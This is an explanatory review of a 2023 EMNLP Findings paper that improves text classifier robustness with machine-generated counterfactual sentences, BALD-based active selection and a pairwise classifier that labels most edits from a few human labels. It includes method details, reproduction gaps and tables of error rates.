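# Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals for Classifier Robustness (Balashankar et al., 2023)

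## Why edited training sentences need new labels

Active generation of pairwise counterfactuals is a method for making text classifiers more robust with little human labelling. A text classifier assigns a sentence to a category, such as positive or negative sentiment. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in the Findings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. A language model writes altered versions of the training sentences, an uncertainty score identifies the informative ones, and a second classifier labels each of these by comparing it with the original sentence. The main claim is that if people label only 10% of the altered sentences and the second classifier labels the rest, the text classifier is nearly as robust as it would be if people labelled them all. Robustness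 here means accuracy on altered sentences that people labelled and that the classifier never trained on.

Ananth Balashankar is the first of the eight authors and Alex Beutel is the last. The others are Xuezhi Wang, Yao Qin, Ben Packer, Nithum Thain, Jilin Chen and Ed H. Chi. All eight did the work at Google, though Beutel had moved to OpenAI by publication. The ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, lists the paper under a different title, *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*.

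### How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong words

Training adjusts a classifier so that its predictions match the labels on its training sentences, and the classifier can use any feature of the text that helps. If most of the horror films in a collection got bad reviews, a classifier can gain accuracy by using the word "horror" to predict a negative label, even though the word names a genre and expresses no opinion. This correlation is spurious because the feature occurs with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, offer a causal test, which is whether changing the feature would change the correct label. Replacing "horror" with "war" in a scathing review would not change its negative label.

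In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view. They consider any correlation between a single word and a label spurious, even that between "amazing" and praise, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark. They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, and the people assembling the data discard each negative sentence containing it with probability *r*. All the positive sentences remain, along with a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones, so the positive share among sentences with "amazing" is 1/(2 − *r*), or two thirds when *r* = 0.5. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't reduce the skew.

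Film reviews also contain words that do carry opinion, so it is not obvious why a model would rely on "horror" as well. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) examines this with a small linear model. One feature, *x*₁, causes the label. Another, *x*₂, does not, but it is correlated with *x*₁ because a shared background factor affects both. Least-squares regression puts all the weight on *x*₁ when it is measured exactly, but gives some to *x*₂ when the measurement is noisy, because *x*₂ then provides extra information about *x*₁. If every coefficient and variance in the formula equals 1, including the variance of the noise, the weights are 0.6 for *x*₁ and 0.2 for *x*₂. Text has no measurement noise as such, but Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents opinion imperfectly, with much the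 same effect, though they call the analogy speculative.

A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* by removing a suspect feature from a text while keeping its meaning, then measuring how much the model's prediction changed. They worked mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They confirmed that BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, used 9 of 10 candidate features for this task, and that its successor RoBERTa used 6. They found no such features in sentiment classification. So the "horror" example probably overstates the problem for sentiment classifiers built on pretrained models. But their test only covers edits that preserve meaning, so a classifier could pass it and still mishandle an edit that turns praise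 into disappointment.

### Breaking the correlation with pairs

A counterfactual is a slightly edited version of a sentence, whose correct label may differ from the original's. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds labelled counterfactuals to a classifier's training data. For example, changing only the words that express the verdict can turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one. Across the pair, "horror" then appears once with each label, so it doesn't help to predict either.

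Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers do this by hand. They took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers, who were asked to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision per review. The resulting dataset had 1,707 pairs for training and smaller sets for validation and testing.

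They then trained several classifiers on different mixtures and tested each on original and revised reviews. Two of them, BERT and a Bi-LSTM (a small recurrent network trained from scratch), show the range.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM on original | Bi-LSTM on revised | BERT on original | BERT on revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
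| Both sets together | 81.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

When trained only on original reviews, the Bi-LSTM classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. When trained only on revised reviews, it did poorly on original ones, as one would expect if "horror" now went with praise. Training on both sets gave 81.7% accuracy on original reviews (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on revised ones. The extra data alone does not explain this improvement, because doubling the number of original reviews raised accuracy on revised ones only to 59.6%, and even 19,000 original reviews raised it only to 68.0%. The researchers also trained a linear model, in which "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors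 of sentiment until the two sets were combined.

BERT lost much less, about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that it was protected by pretraining on a large body of text, where the spurious patterns may not hold. The base classifier in the Google method (the model to be made robust) is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so it starts from a similar position. BERT still gained from the pairs, both on film reviews and in out-of-domain tests, which use data from a source not used in training. BERT trained on pairs scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of original reviews. Not every later study has found such a benefit.

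However, the revisions were expensive. Each took about five minutes, for which workers were paid $0.65, and the whole study, which included a similar exercise for natural language inference, cost $10,778.14. At those rates, revising each of IMDb's 25,000 training reviews once would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $16,000.

### Machine-written edits arrive without labels

Language models can write the edits at almost no cost, but the edits come without labels. Kaushik's crowd workers knew the right label in advance because their instructions specified it. A general-purpose generator such as Polyjuice, which Balashankar and colleagues use, changes a sentence without a target label, so a person or a model has to label the result afterwards.

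The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the label changes. Adding three words to "This movie is great" to make "This movie is supposed to be great" changes the sentiment. The kind of edit is not a much better guide. Replacing the noun "grace" in "This movie is full of grace" flips the label if the new noun is "mistakes" but not if it is "finesse". Whether the label changes also depends on the task. Changing "The lady has three children" to "The lady has many children" does not affect the sentiment, but in natural language inference it can turn a contradiction into an entailment.

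Many methods assume label invariance, meaning that an edited sentence, or counterfactual, keeps the original's label. Balashankar and colleagues write *y* for the original's label, *y*′ for the counterfactual's, and δ for the probability that the two differ. Label invariance sets δ to zero, whereas they assume it lies strictly between zero and one.

*Polyjuice* (Wu et al., 2021) provides a rough measurement of δ. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to label their generator's output for sentiment, natural language inference and duplicate-question detection (whether two questions ask the same thing). Between 40% and 63% of the edits kept the original label, depending on the task. Label invariance would therefore have mislabelled 37% to 60% of the edits, and the opposite rule, that every edit flips the label, would have mislabelled the other 40% to 63%. For two of the three tasks, the researchers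 increased the number of flips by deliberately choosing more examples whose labels are easy to flip. A generator confined to synonyms would presumably flip far fewer labels, but neither rule is close to accurate for one that also negates, inserts and deletes.

Telling the generator which label to aim for does not guarantee that the edited sentence will have that label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, rewrite texts to change their labels, and asked 90 people to label the results. On movie-review sentences from SST-2, the sentiment dataset that Balashankar and colleagues also use, only 42% to 73% of the rewrites had changed sentiment in the readers' judgement, depending on the model and the prompting method. A pipeline that took the intended label as the true one would have mislabelled the rest. On natural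 language inference, all the rewrites had changed label. Each figure is based on only 45 rewrites, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Three ways to get the labels, and what is wrong with each

Paying people to label the edited sentences is the most dependable option. It can cost less than Kaushik's study did, because judging a sentence is much quicker than rewriting one. Wu and colleagues report a median of 10 seconds per counterfactual, or about 36 seconds for each usable one in natural language inference after they removed careless annotators and clumsy sentences. They paid $2.50 for roughly 15 minutes of labelling. At that pace, a thousand usable labels take about ten hours. That is affordable, but the expense becomes a real obstacle when the augmentation set runs to many thousands of sentences, or when every new task and kind of edit needs its own round of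 labelling. If people also write the edits, they overlook some. Given "It is great for kids", a human editor will probably think of "not great" but may well miss "great for no one".

Keeping the original label after an edit, known as label invariance, requires no new labeling. It is reasonable when the generator only paraphrases or substitutes synonyms, as in much of the research on adversarial attacks. With other edits, it can produce wrong labels that harm the classifier. If the training data contain "This movie is supposed to be great" with a positive label, the classifier learns that "great" means praise regardless of context, which is the error augmentation should correct. A common fix is to reverse the label for negations and keep it for all other edits. That rule still mislabels this example when the generator makes it by inserting "supposed to be", because insertions keep the original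 label.

The remaining option, which Balashankar and colleagues call "trust", is to let the base classifier label the counterfactuals and then train it further on those labels. The labels are far better than those from a blanket rule. When Wu and colleagues collected the edits that had changed the correct label, the best publicly available classifiers they tried still labeled 84.9% of them correctly for sentiment and 75.3% for question pairs, compared with 93.8% and 87.5% for the unedited sentences. But if the classifier already labels an edit correctly, training on that label teaches it little, and if it labels the edit wrongly, training reinforces a mistake that the right label could have corrected.

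A weighted version of the same idea multiplies the classifier's confidence in each label on the original by its confidence in that label on the edit, and takes the label with the larger product. This can make the labels worse, because high confidence in the original's label can outweigh the prediction for the edit, so the edit keeps the original label as if label invariance held. If the classifier gives the original a 95% chance of being positive and, correctly, gives the edit only 20%, the product is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for positive and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for negative. The edit therefore gets a positive label, even though the classifier had detected the flip to negative.

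Using a different model as the judge does not solve this problem either. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with their human readers on the share of edits that flipped the label, and even the best model was off by 22.78 percentage points on average. Classifiers fine-tuned on the task's own dataset, as a base classifier is, were poor judges even though they were among the most accurate on ordinary test sentences. They were furthest from the human figure about twice as often as they were closest to it. The researchers concluded that a fully automatic pipeline is not enough and that people have to stay involved.

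Balashankar and colleagues have people label a small share of the counterfactuals. Those labels train an auxiliary model they call a pairwise classifier, which predicts a counterfactual's label using the counterfactual, the original sentence and the original's known label. For example, the base classifier receives only "This movie is supposed to be great", while the pairwise classifier also uses "This movie is great" and its positive label, so it can learn how adding "supposed to be" affects a label.

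## Generating, selecting and labelling the counterfactuals

The method uses three models: the base classifier *f*, a text generator and the pairwise classifier *h*. Balashankar and colleagues combine them in six steps:

1. Train *f* on the original labelled sentences.
2. Generate counterfactuals from those sentences.
3. Score the counterfactuals by uncertainty and select the most informative ones.
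4. Have people label 100 counterfactuals, and train *h* on them.
5. Use *h* to label another 900.
6. Fine-tune *f* on all 1,000.

They do this for sentiment classification, with 4,000 sentences from SST-2, and for duplicate-question detection, with 20,000 question pairs from Quora (the QQP dataset). For QQP, the generator edits only the second question. If "help a friend" becomes "play with a friend" in a question about depression, the two questions are no longer duplicates.

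In both tasks they train *f* first, with standard settings, because later steps use its predictions. The paper links to public RoBERTa models that others had already fine-tuned for these tasks, and it is not clear whether *f* started from those or was trained only on the 4,000 sentences or 20,000 pairs.

### Generating edits with Polyjuice

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each training example is a single string containing the original sentence, followed by a control code that names the kind of change, the edited sentence with blanks where it changed, and the words that fill the blanks. GPT-2 continues text from left to right, so a user can supply the start of this string, up to any point, and the model completes the rest. Given "It is great for kids", the negation code and the frame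 "It is … great for …", it can fill the blanks with "not" and "children". Given only the original sentence, it also generates the code and the edited sentence with its blanks.

Balashankar and colleagues use eight control codes, which this report calls edit types. The examples below all start from the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman".

| Edit type | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
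| Quantifier | Changes a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| Shuffle | Moves or swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| Lexical | Replaces one word or noun phrase, keeping the part of speech | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase, keeping the rest of the grammar | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| Insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
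| Delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| Restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

The control codes don't always produce the requested type of edit. Wu and colleagues tried 300 prompts per code and counted a success if at least one of the top three outputs had the requested type. Adding the negation code raised the success rate from 5% to 47%, but adding the quantifier code raised it only from 50% to 56%. Some requests are impossible, such as shuffling "the movie is good", and others conflict with where the user put the blanks. Anyone repeating the study should therefore identify each edit's type from the finished sentence, especially since one of the rival labelling rules depends on that type.

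Some outputs are also not good English. Wu and colleagues discard an edit if its log-probability under GPT-2 is more than 10 points lower than the original's. In a separate check, crowd workers judged 78% of SST-2 edits and 76% of Quora edits likely to have been written by native speakers. These rates are acceptable when a person sees every sentence and can reject the bad ones, but *h* must label every sentence. Balashankar and colleagues warn that their method may produce ungrammatical or meaningless sentences, particularly because active selection can push the generator towards unusual text, and they say that new filters would be needed.

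They also warn that the generator might add a word for a social group to a sentence, and that the sentence might then get a negative label because of prejudice in the text the models learned from. Training *f* on such examples would teach it a new spurious correlation. They recommend combining the method with separate techniques for reducing bias.

Polyjuice's training pairs include the edited IMDb reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, which Balashankar and colleagues use as an out-of-domain test. Polyjuice was therefore probably trained on some of the test text, though without sentiment labels.

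### Selecting by disagreement

Human labels are scarce, so it makes sense to spend them on sentences that will teach the model most. The selection score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced. For an input *x* it is

H[*y* | *x*, *D*] − E_θ H[*y* | *x*, θ]

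Here *D* is the training data, θ is a setting of the model's parameters, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has probability 1, to 1 bit, when each has probability 0.5. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. The first term is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is how much learning the label of *x* would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

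A trained neural network has only one parameter setting, so it needs some way to imitate the others. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout can do this. Dropout disables a random share of the network's units at each training step, and normally stops once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout it stays on, so that each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction, roughly as if the parameters had changed. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used such passes to estimate BALD. With just two passes, the arithmetic looks like this:

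| Probability of "positive" in each pass | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

A rule based only on the averaged prediction would rank the first two rows equally. BALD ranks the first higher because each pass is confident but the two conflict. "This movie is supposed to be great" might produce this pattern if one pass relies mostly on "great" and another on "supposed", and a human label would show which is right. "The film lasts two hours" might produce the second pattern because it expresses no opinion, and the model would learn little from a label. Houlsby and colleagues point out that selecting on plain entropy can mean repeatedly requesting labels for inherently ambiguous examples. However, BALD's practical advantage over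 plain entropy can be small. On images of handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues needed 335 labelled images to reach 5% error with BALD, 355 with plain entropy and 835 with random selection.

The equation that Balashankar and colleagues print is different from this one. Its second term averages over original sentences instead of parameter settings:

H[*y*′ | *x*′, *X*, *Y*] − E_*x* H[*y*′ | *x*′, *x*, *f*(*x*)]

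Here *x*′ is the counterfactual, *x* is an original sentence, and *X* and *Y* are the original sentences and their labels. Read literally, the formula scores how much knowing the original reduces uncertainty about the counterfactual's label. It would also pair each counterfactual with originals it didn't come from. Since the accompanying text cites BALD and Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers probably computed the standard BALD score and wrote it loosely.

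The paper is less clear about which model's uncertainty was scored. The introduction describes counterfactuals in the region where *f* is uncertain, but the method section uses the probabilities from *h*. The choice matters because high uncertainty in *f* identifies sentences that *f* needs to learn from, while high uncertainty in *h* identifies sentences that *h* would label unreliably, which is a good reason to have people label them instead.

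### Choosing from a pool or writing new edits

Balashankar and colleagues test two forms of selection. In p-CAPC, they generate a fixed pool of counterfactuals with Polyjuice and use the score to choose from it, without retraining the generator. In s-CAPC, they fine-tune the generator to produce new counterfactuals with high scores. (CAPC, described below, is a version of the pairwise classifier.) *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017) drew the same distinction for images, between choosing from a pool and synthesising new queries. Using a pool is simpler, but the pool may contain no sentence that exposes a particular weakness in the classifier. Synthesis can create such a sentence, though it can also produce bad English.

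For synthesis, Balashankar and colleagues cite *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2019). Tran and colleagues select the image with the highest BALD score, have a person label it, generate a near-copy and give the copy the same label. They argue that the copy is also informative, because the score barely changes with a small step in any direction from its peak. That argument does not carry over well to text, where the smallest step is a whole word and one word can reverse the meaning. Copying the label also assumes label invariance, which *h* is supposed to replace. Balashankar and colleagues describe generating from a counterfactual with *low* uncertainty, whereas Tran and colleagues start from the most informative example. Balashankar and colleagues don't explain this difference, which could be a slip or a deliberate change.

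Wu and colleagues instead select edits for labelling by variety. They describe each edit by the words it changes, its control code and its grammatical structure, then repeatedly pick the one least similar to those already picked. This spreads the labels over many kinds of change, but ignores the classifier, so some labels go to edits it already handles. BALD uses the classifier to score examples, but can select near-duplicates. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that BALD's designers meant it to pick one example at a time and retrain after each, but most users save time by taking a whole batch of top scorers. If "not great" scores highly, "isn't great" probably does too, so a batch can contain both. BALD also ignores which inputs the model will face in use, so a garbled sentence that nobody would write can score well. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out to fix this.

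The two approaches may overlap in these experiments. The human-labelled counterfactuals come from Wu and colleagues, so they had been chosen partly by similarity before Balashankar and colleagues applied any uncertainty score.

### Training the pairwise classifier

The basic version of *h*, called PC for "pairwise counterfactual", works from the original *x*, its label *y* and the counterfactual *x*′. Its training loss is the average, over the human-labelled counterfactuals, of

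CE(*h*(*x*, *x*′, *y*), *y*′)

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that *h* assigns to the correct label, *y*′. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Giving *h* the original's label *y* makes the task easier because *h* only has to predict whether the edit reverses that label. For example, given that "This movie is full of grace" is positive, *h* has to predict whether the edit to "mistakes" or "finesse" makes it negative. A good sentiment classifier could probably label both edits without the original. The comparison should help more with a long or sarcastic review whose overall verdict is hard to determine, because the original's label provides that verdict.

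The classifier-aware version, CAPC, also receives the base classifier's predictions on both sentences:

*y*′ = *h*(*x*, *x*′, *y*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

If *f* predicts different labels for the two sentences, that is evidence of a flip. If it predicts the same label for both, *h* can learn when not to rely on that prediction. For example, *f* might predict "positive" for both "this movie was amazing" and "this movie was supposed to be amazing". After training on a few such pairs where people labelled the second sentence negative, *h* can correct the same error in others. An earlier draft, *Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022), compares this to boosting, in which each new model learns from the errors of the previous one. The draft uses the comparison to suggest why a small number of labels might be enough, but doesn't prove it, and a hundred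 labels spread over eight edit types is only about 12 per type.

In practice, *h* is also a RoBERTa model. Its input is one sequence containing the two sentences, the original's label and, for CAPC, the two predictions, separated by special markers.

### Labelling the other 900

Once trained, *h* labels the remaining 900 counterfactuals. Balashankar and colleagues compare it with the three rules described earlier: label invariance with the exception for negations ("invariant"), trust, and the weighted version of trust. The table applies these three rules to edits of "This movie is great". The probabilities are invented, and *f* gives the original a 95% chance of being positive.

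| Edit | Type | Positive probability from *f* | Correct label | Invariant | Trust | Weighted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is not great | Negation | 0.03 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| This movie is too long to be great | Insert | 0.20 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| This movie is supposed to be great | Insert | 0.80 | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive |
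| This movie is exquisite | Lexical | 0.97 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Weighted trust so often repeats the original's label because it reverses the label only if *f* is more confident in the new label on the edit than in the old label on the original. Let *a* be the probability *f* gives the original's label on the original, and *b* the probability it gives that same label on the edit. The rule multiplies the two probabilities for each label and picks the label with the larger product, so it keeps the original's label when *ab* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which simplifies to *a* + *b* > 1. If *a* = 0.95, a reversal requires more than 95% confidence in the new label. Classifiers are usually very confident about sentences like those they trained on, so the rule reverses few labels.

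The 2022 draft defines the invariant rule without the exception for negations but has the same error rates for that rule as the published paper, so it is unclear which definition the experiments used.

Three other comparisons isolate parts of the method. "Training" uses only the 100 human-labelled counterfactuals. "Random" trains a pairwise classifier on unrelated sentences from the original dataset, to test whether it matters that one sentence is an edit of the other. "Human" uses human labels for all 1,000, as an upper reference point.

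The labels from *h* go into the training set at full weight, however uncertain they are. Balashankar and colleagues call the resulting risk label drift and say they do not control for it. If *h* mislabels a kind of edit, *f* learns the mistake from every example of it, and the errors could build up over repeated rounds of selection and labelling. Having people check the least certain labels would be a simple precaution. In the fixed-pool setting, someone repeating the work could also measure the problem directly, because the whole set already has human labels and the experiment only withholds 900 of them.

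### Fine-tuning the base classifier

The last step fine-tunes *f* on the 1,000 labelled counterfactuals. The objective is again cross-entropy, averaged first within each edit type and then across types. The paper doesn't specify the weights for the second average. If they are equal, a rare type counts as much as a common one. The published settings for the two classifiers are as follows.

| Setting | *f*, on the counterfactuals | *h* |
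|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size | 16 | 32 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 20 | 50 |
| Sequence length | 120 | 240 |

The researchers chose the settings for *h* with a grid search but don't list the values they tried. The learning rate for *h* is ten times that for *f*, and at least 25 times what Wu and colleagues used to fine-tune RoBERTa on the same tasks. Rates that high can make such a model fail to train, so lower ones are worth trying too.

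### What someone repeating the work must decide

Steps 1, 2 and 6 are fairly easy to reproduce, since Polyjuice and RoBERTa are both public. Active selection is harder because the paper omits much of the procedure, including the number of dropout passes, the number of selection rounds and how many sentences each round added. As a precedent, Gal and colleagues used 100 rounds of 10 images each, but that schedule would use up all 1,000 sentences here, and 100 human labels would last only ten rounds.

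If the score comes from *h*, *h* needs some labelled counterfactuals before it can select any, and the paper doesn't mention a starting set. The first batch could be chosen at random or scored with *f*. It is also unclear what the selection is for. In one passage, people label the most uncertain examples, which would mean the selection chooses the 100. In another, the aim is to discover informative counterfactuals for *h* to label, which would mean it chooses the 900. The new sentences in s-CAPC have no existing human labels, so if any of them were among the 100, someone must have labelled them, but the paper doesn't describe this.

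The largest omission is how to fine-tune the generator. The paper says that s-CAPC maximises the BALD score but gives no loss function for Polyjuice, and gradients can't pass directly through a choice between whole words. One workable substitute is to generate many edits, fine-tune Polyjuice on the highest-scoring ones that pass the fluency filter, and repeat. Another is reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. The two methods could produce quite different sentences, so failing to match the published s-CAPC results would not by itself show that those results were wrong.

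## What the experiments show

Wu and colleagues had paid people to label 2,000 Polyjuice counterfactuals of SST-2 sentences and 1,911 of Quora question pairs. For each task, Balashankar and colleagues used 1,000 of these for training and kept the rest, 1,000 sentences and 911 question pairs, as the main test set. Most of the methods they compare differ only in how they label the 900 training counterfactuals that have no human label. They also tested the sentiment classifiers on six out-of-domain datasets.

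### Accuracy on held-out counterfactuals

The abstract reports an 18–20% improvement in robustness. The paper shows overall accuracy only in bar charts, but for sentiment it also lists the error rate for each edit type. The table gives these rates in per cent for the main methods, with a simple average over the eight types. In the last column, neither *f* nor the pairwise classifier *h* was trained on the edit type being tested.

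| Edit type | No augmentation | Invariant | Trust | 100 human labels only | s-CAPC | s-CAPC, type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Quantifier | 18.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Lexical | 21.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Resemantic | 20.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 13.3 |
| Insert | 17.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Delete | 21.0 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
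| Restructure | 18.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Shuffle | 17.4 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 9.4 |

The full method, s-CAPC, reduces the average error from 19.2% to 1.9%. The 100 human labels alone reduce it to 5.0%, which is about four fifths of the gain. The 900 machine-labelled counterfactuals provide the other fifth, but they still remove about three in five of the remaining errors.

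Adding 900 counterfactuals with poor labels raised the average error from 5.0% to 7.3% with the invariant rule, 6.9% with trust and 7.8% with weighted trust. Under the first two, the increase was largest for negation, where error rates were about three times as high as with the human labels alone. This supports the paper's premise that label quality matters.

The bar charts for both tasks support the main claim that s-CAPC nearly matches full human labelling. Balashankar and colleagues also increased the share of human labels from 10% to 100% and found no significant improvement, although with an error rate near 2%, little improvement was possible. Augmentation did not reduce accuracy on the unedited test data, where the methods performed similarly on SST-2 and the pairwise methods did better than the simpler rules on question pairs.

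However, this test is close to the training data. The same generator produced both sets of counterfactuals, and the same pool of crowd workers labelled them. Each worker labelled three edits of the same original, and Balashankar and colleagues don't say whether they kept such edits together when they split the data. If they didn't, *f* could have been trained on "This movie is full of finesse" and then tested on "This movie is full of mistakes".

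The error rates also suggest that *f* learned something specific to this data. Without augmentation, the error rate is between 17% and 21% for every edit type, including the replacement of a single word. If *f* mainly had trouble with particular edits, such as negations, the rates should vary more. A hundred labels may have helped so much partly because they taught *f* what Polyjuice's sentences look like and how the crowd labels them. Wu and colleagues report that when one of the Polyjuice researchers labelled 100 of the sentiment counterfactuals, the labels matched the crowd's only 88% of the time. With s-CAPC, *f* matches the crowd about 98% of the time, so some of its last few points of accuracy may reflect the crowd's labelling habits more than a better grasp of sentiment.

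The small standard errors also don't indicate how much the results would change with new sentences. Balashankar and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times, varying the models' random starting points and the split of the training data. They calculated standard errors by dividing the spread between runs by the square root of 1,000, so a spread of 3 points becomes a standard error of about 0.1. But the runs are not independent, because they reuse the same counterfactuals.

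The tables have no error bars. With 1,000 test sentences, the difference between 5.0% and 1.9% is about 31 sentences, which is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. Differences between edit types are much less certain. If the types are equally common, each has about 125 test sentences, and the gap between s-CAPC's best and worst types is one sentence.

### What the pairwise classifier contributes

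To test whether *h* can label unfamiliar kinds of edit, Balashankar and colleagues removed one edit type at a time from its training data, then had it label edits of that type for *f*. The average error was 3.8% for both PC and CAPC, 2.4% for p-CAPC and 2.0% for s-CAPC. All four are lower than the 5.0% from human labels alone, so *h* can apply what it learns from some edit types to others. A pairwise classifier trained on unrelated sentences gave an average error of 5.2%, so the benefit depends on one sentence in the pair being an edit of the other.

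PC and CAPC have equal averages but differ widely across types of edit. CAPC, which also receives the predictions from *f*, did much better on quantifiers (2.2% against 5.4% for PC) but worse on insertions and deletions (4.6% and 4.7%, against 2.1% for PC on each). So the predictions from *f* are helpful for some types of edit and misleading for others, at least when *h* has no labelled examples of the type.

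The published table has no result for CAPC trained on all eight types, but the 2022 draft lists an average error of 2.6%. Together, the two versions suggest that labelling by *h* reduces the error from 5.0% to 2.6%, and that synthesising new counterfactuals reduces it further to 1.9%. Most of the gain beyond the human labels on this test therefore comes from the pairwise classifier, with a smaller part from active generation.

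A harder test withholds an edit type from both *h* and *f*. This is closer to ordinary use, where sentences differ from the training data in unplanned ways. The average error is 9.4%, about half the rate without augmentation but five times the rate when *f* trains on every type. Insertions and deletions hold up best, perhaps because each is the reverse of the other. Quantifier and resemantic edits have error rates of about 13%. The average is higher than for any of the simpler methods, though those methods trained on the withheld type. Balashankar and colleagues call the results comparable with those of the simpler methods, and conclude that *f* needs training on diverse types of edit.

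This result may describe either s-CAPC or CAPC. The published table attributes it to s-CAPC, but all eight figures are identical to the 2022 draft's figures for CAPC, which does not use active selection. The draft also includes PC's results on the same test, which the published table omits. PC's average error was 5.7%, and it did better than CAPC on seven of the eight types. The simplest version of the pairwise classifier may therefore be the best choice for edits that the training data do not cover.

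Balashankar and colleagues also tested the labels from *h* on CheckList, a collection of tests for specific language skills. They used the labels to estimate a model's error rate and measured how far the estimate was from the true rate. On the original CheckList data, the pairwise methods gave no significant improvement over the human-labelled examples alone. The pairwise methods did better in an artificial version where 10% of the training edits changed the label but 90% of the test edits did. *h* therefore seems to remain useful when labels flip much more often in the test data than in the training data.

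### Results on other sources of text

The six out-of-domain datasets are IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews, Amazon clothing reviews, tweets from SemEval (a series of language-processing competitions), and two sets of edited IMDb reviews. Researchers wrote the edits in the IMDb contrast set, while IMDb-CAD contains the crowd-written revisions from Kaushik and colleagues. For all six tests, *f* trained only on SST-2 sentences and their counterfactuals. The "domain-trained" model, included as a reference point, trained on about 3,400 examples from the same source as the test data.

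| Test set | No augmentation | CAPC | p-CAPC | s-CAPC | Domain-trained | Error reduction, CAPC | Error reduction, s-CAPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 9.2% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 22% | 22% |
| Yelp | 15.7% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon | 20.0% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 14% | 36% |
| SemEval | 15.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 11% | 22% |
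| IMDb contrast set | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 23% | 29% |
| IMDb-CAD | 13.5% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 24% | 27% |

The reductions are relative to the error without augmentation. For s-CAPC they range from 22% to 36%, above the 14–21% in the abstract. The abstract's range fits CAPC's reductions on IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, which are 22%, 17% and 14%. The 2022 draft has only those three out-of-domain datasets, and its abstract gives the same headline figures. The published abstract seems to understate the results for the final method.

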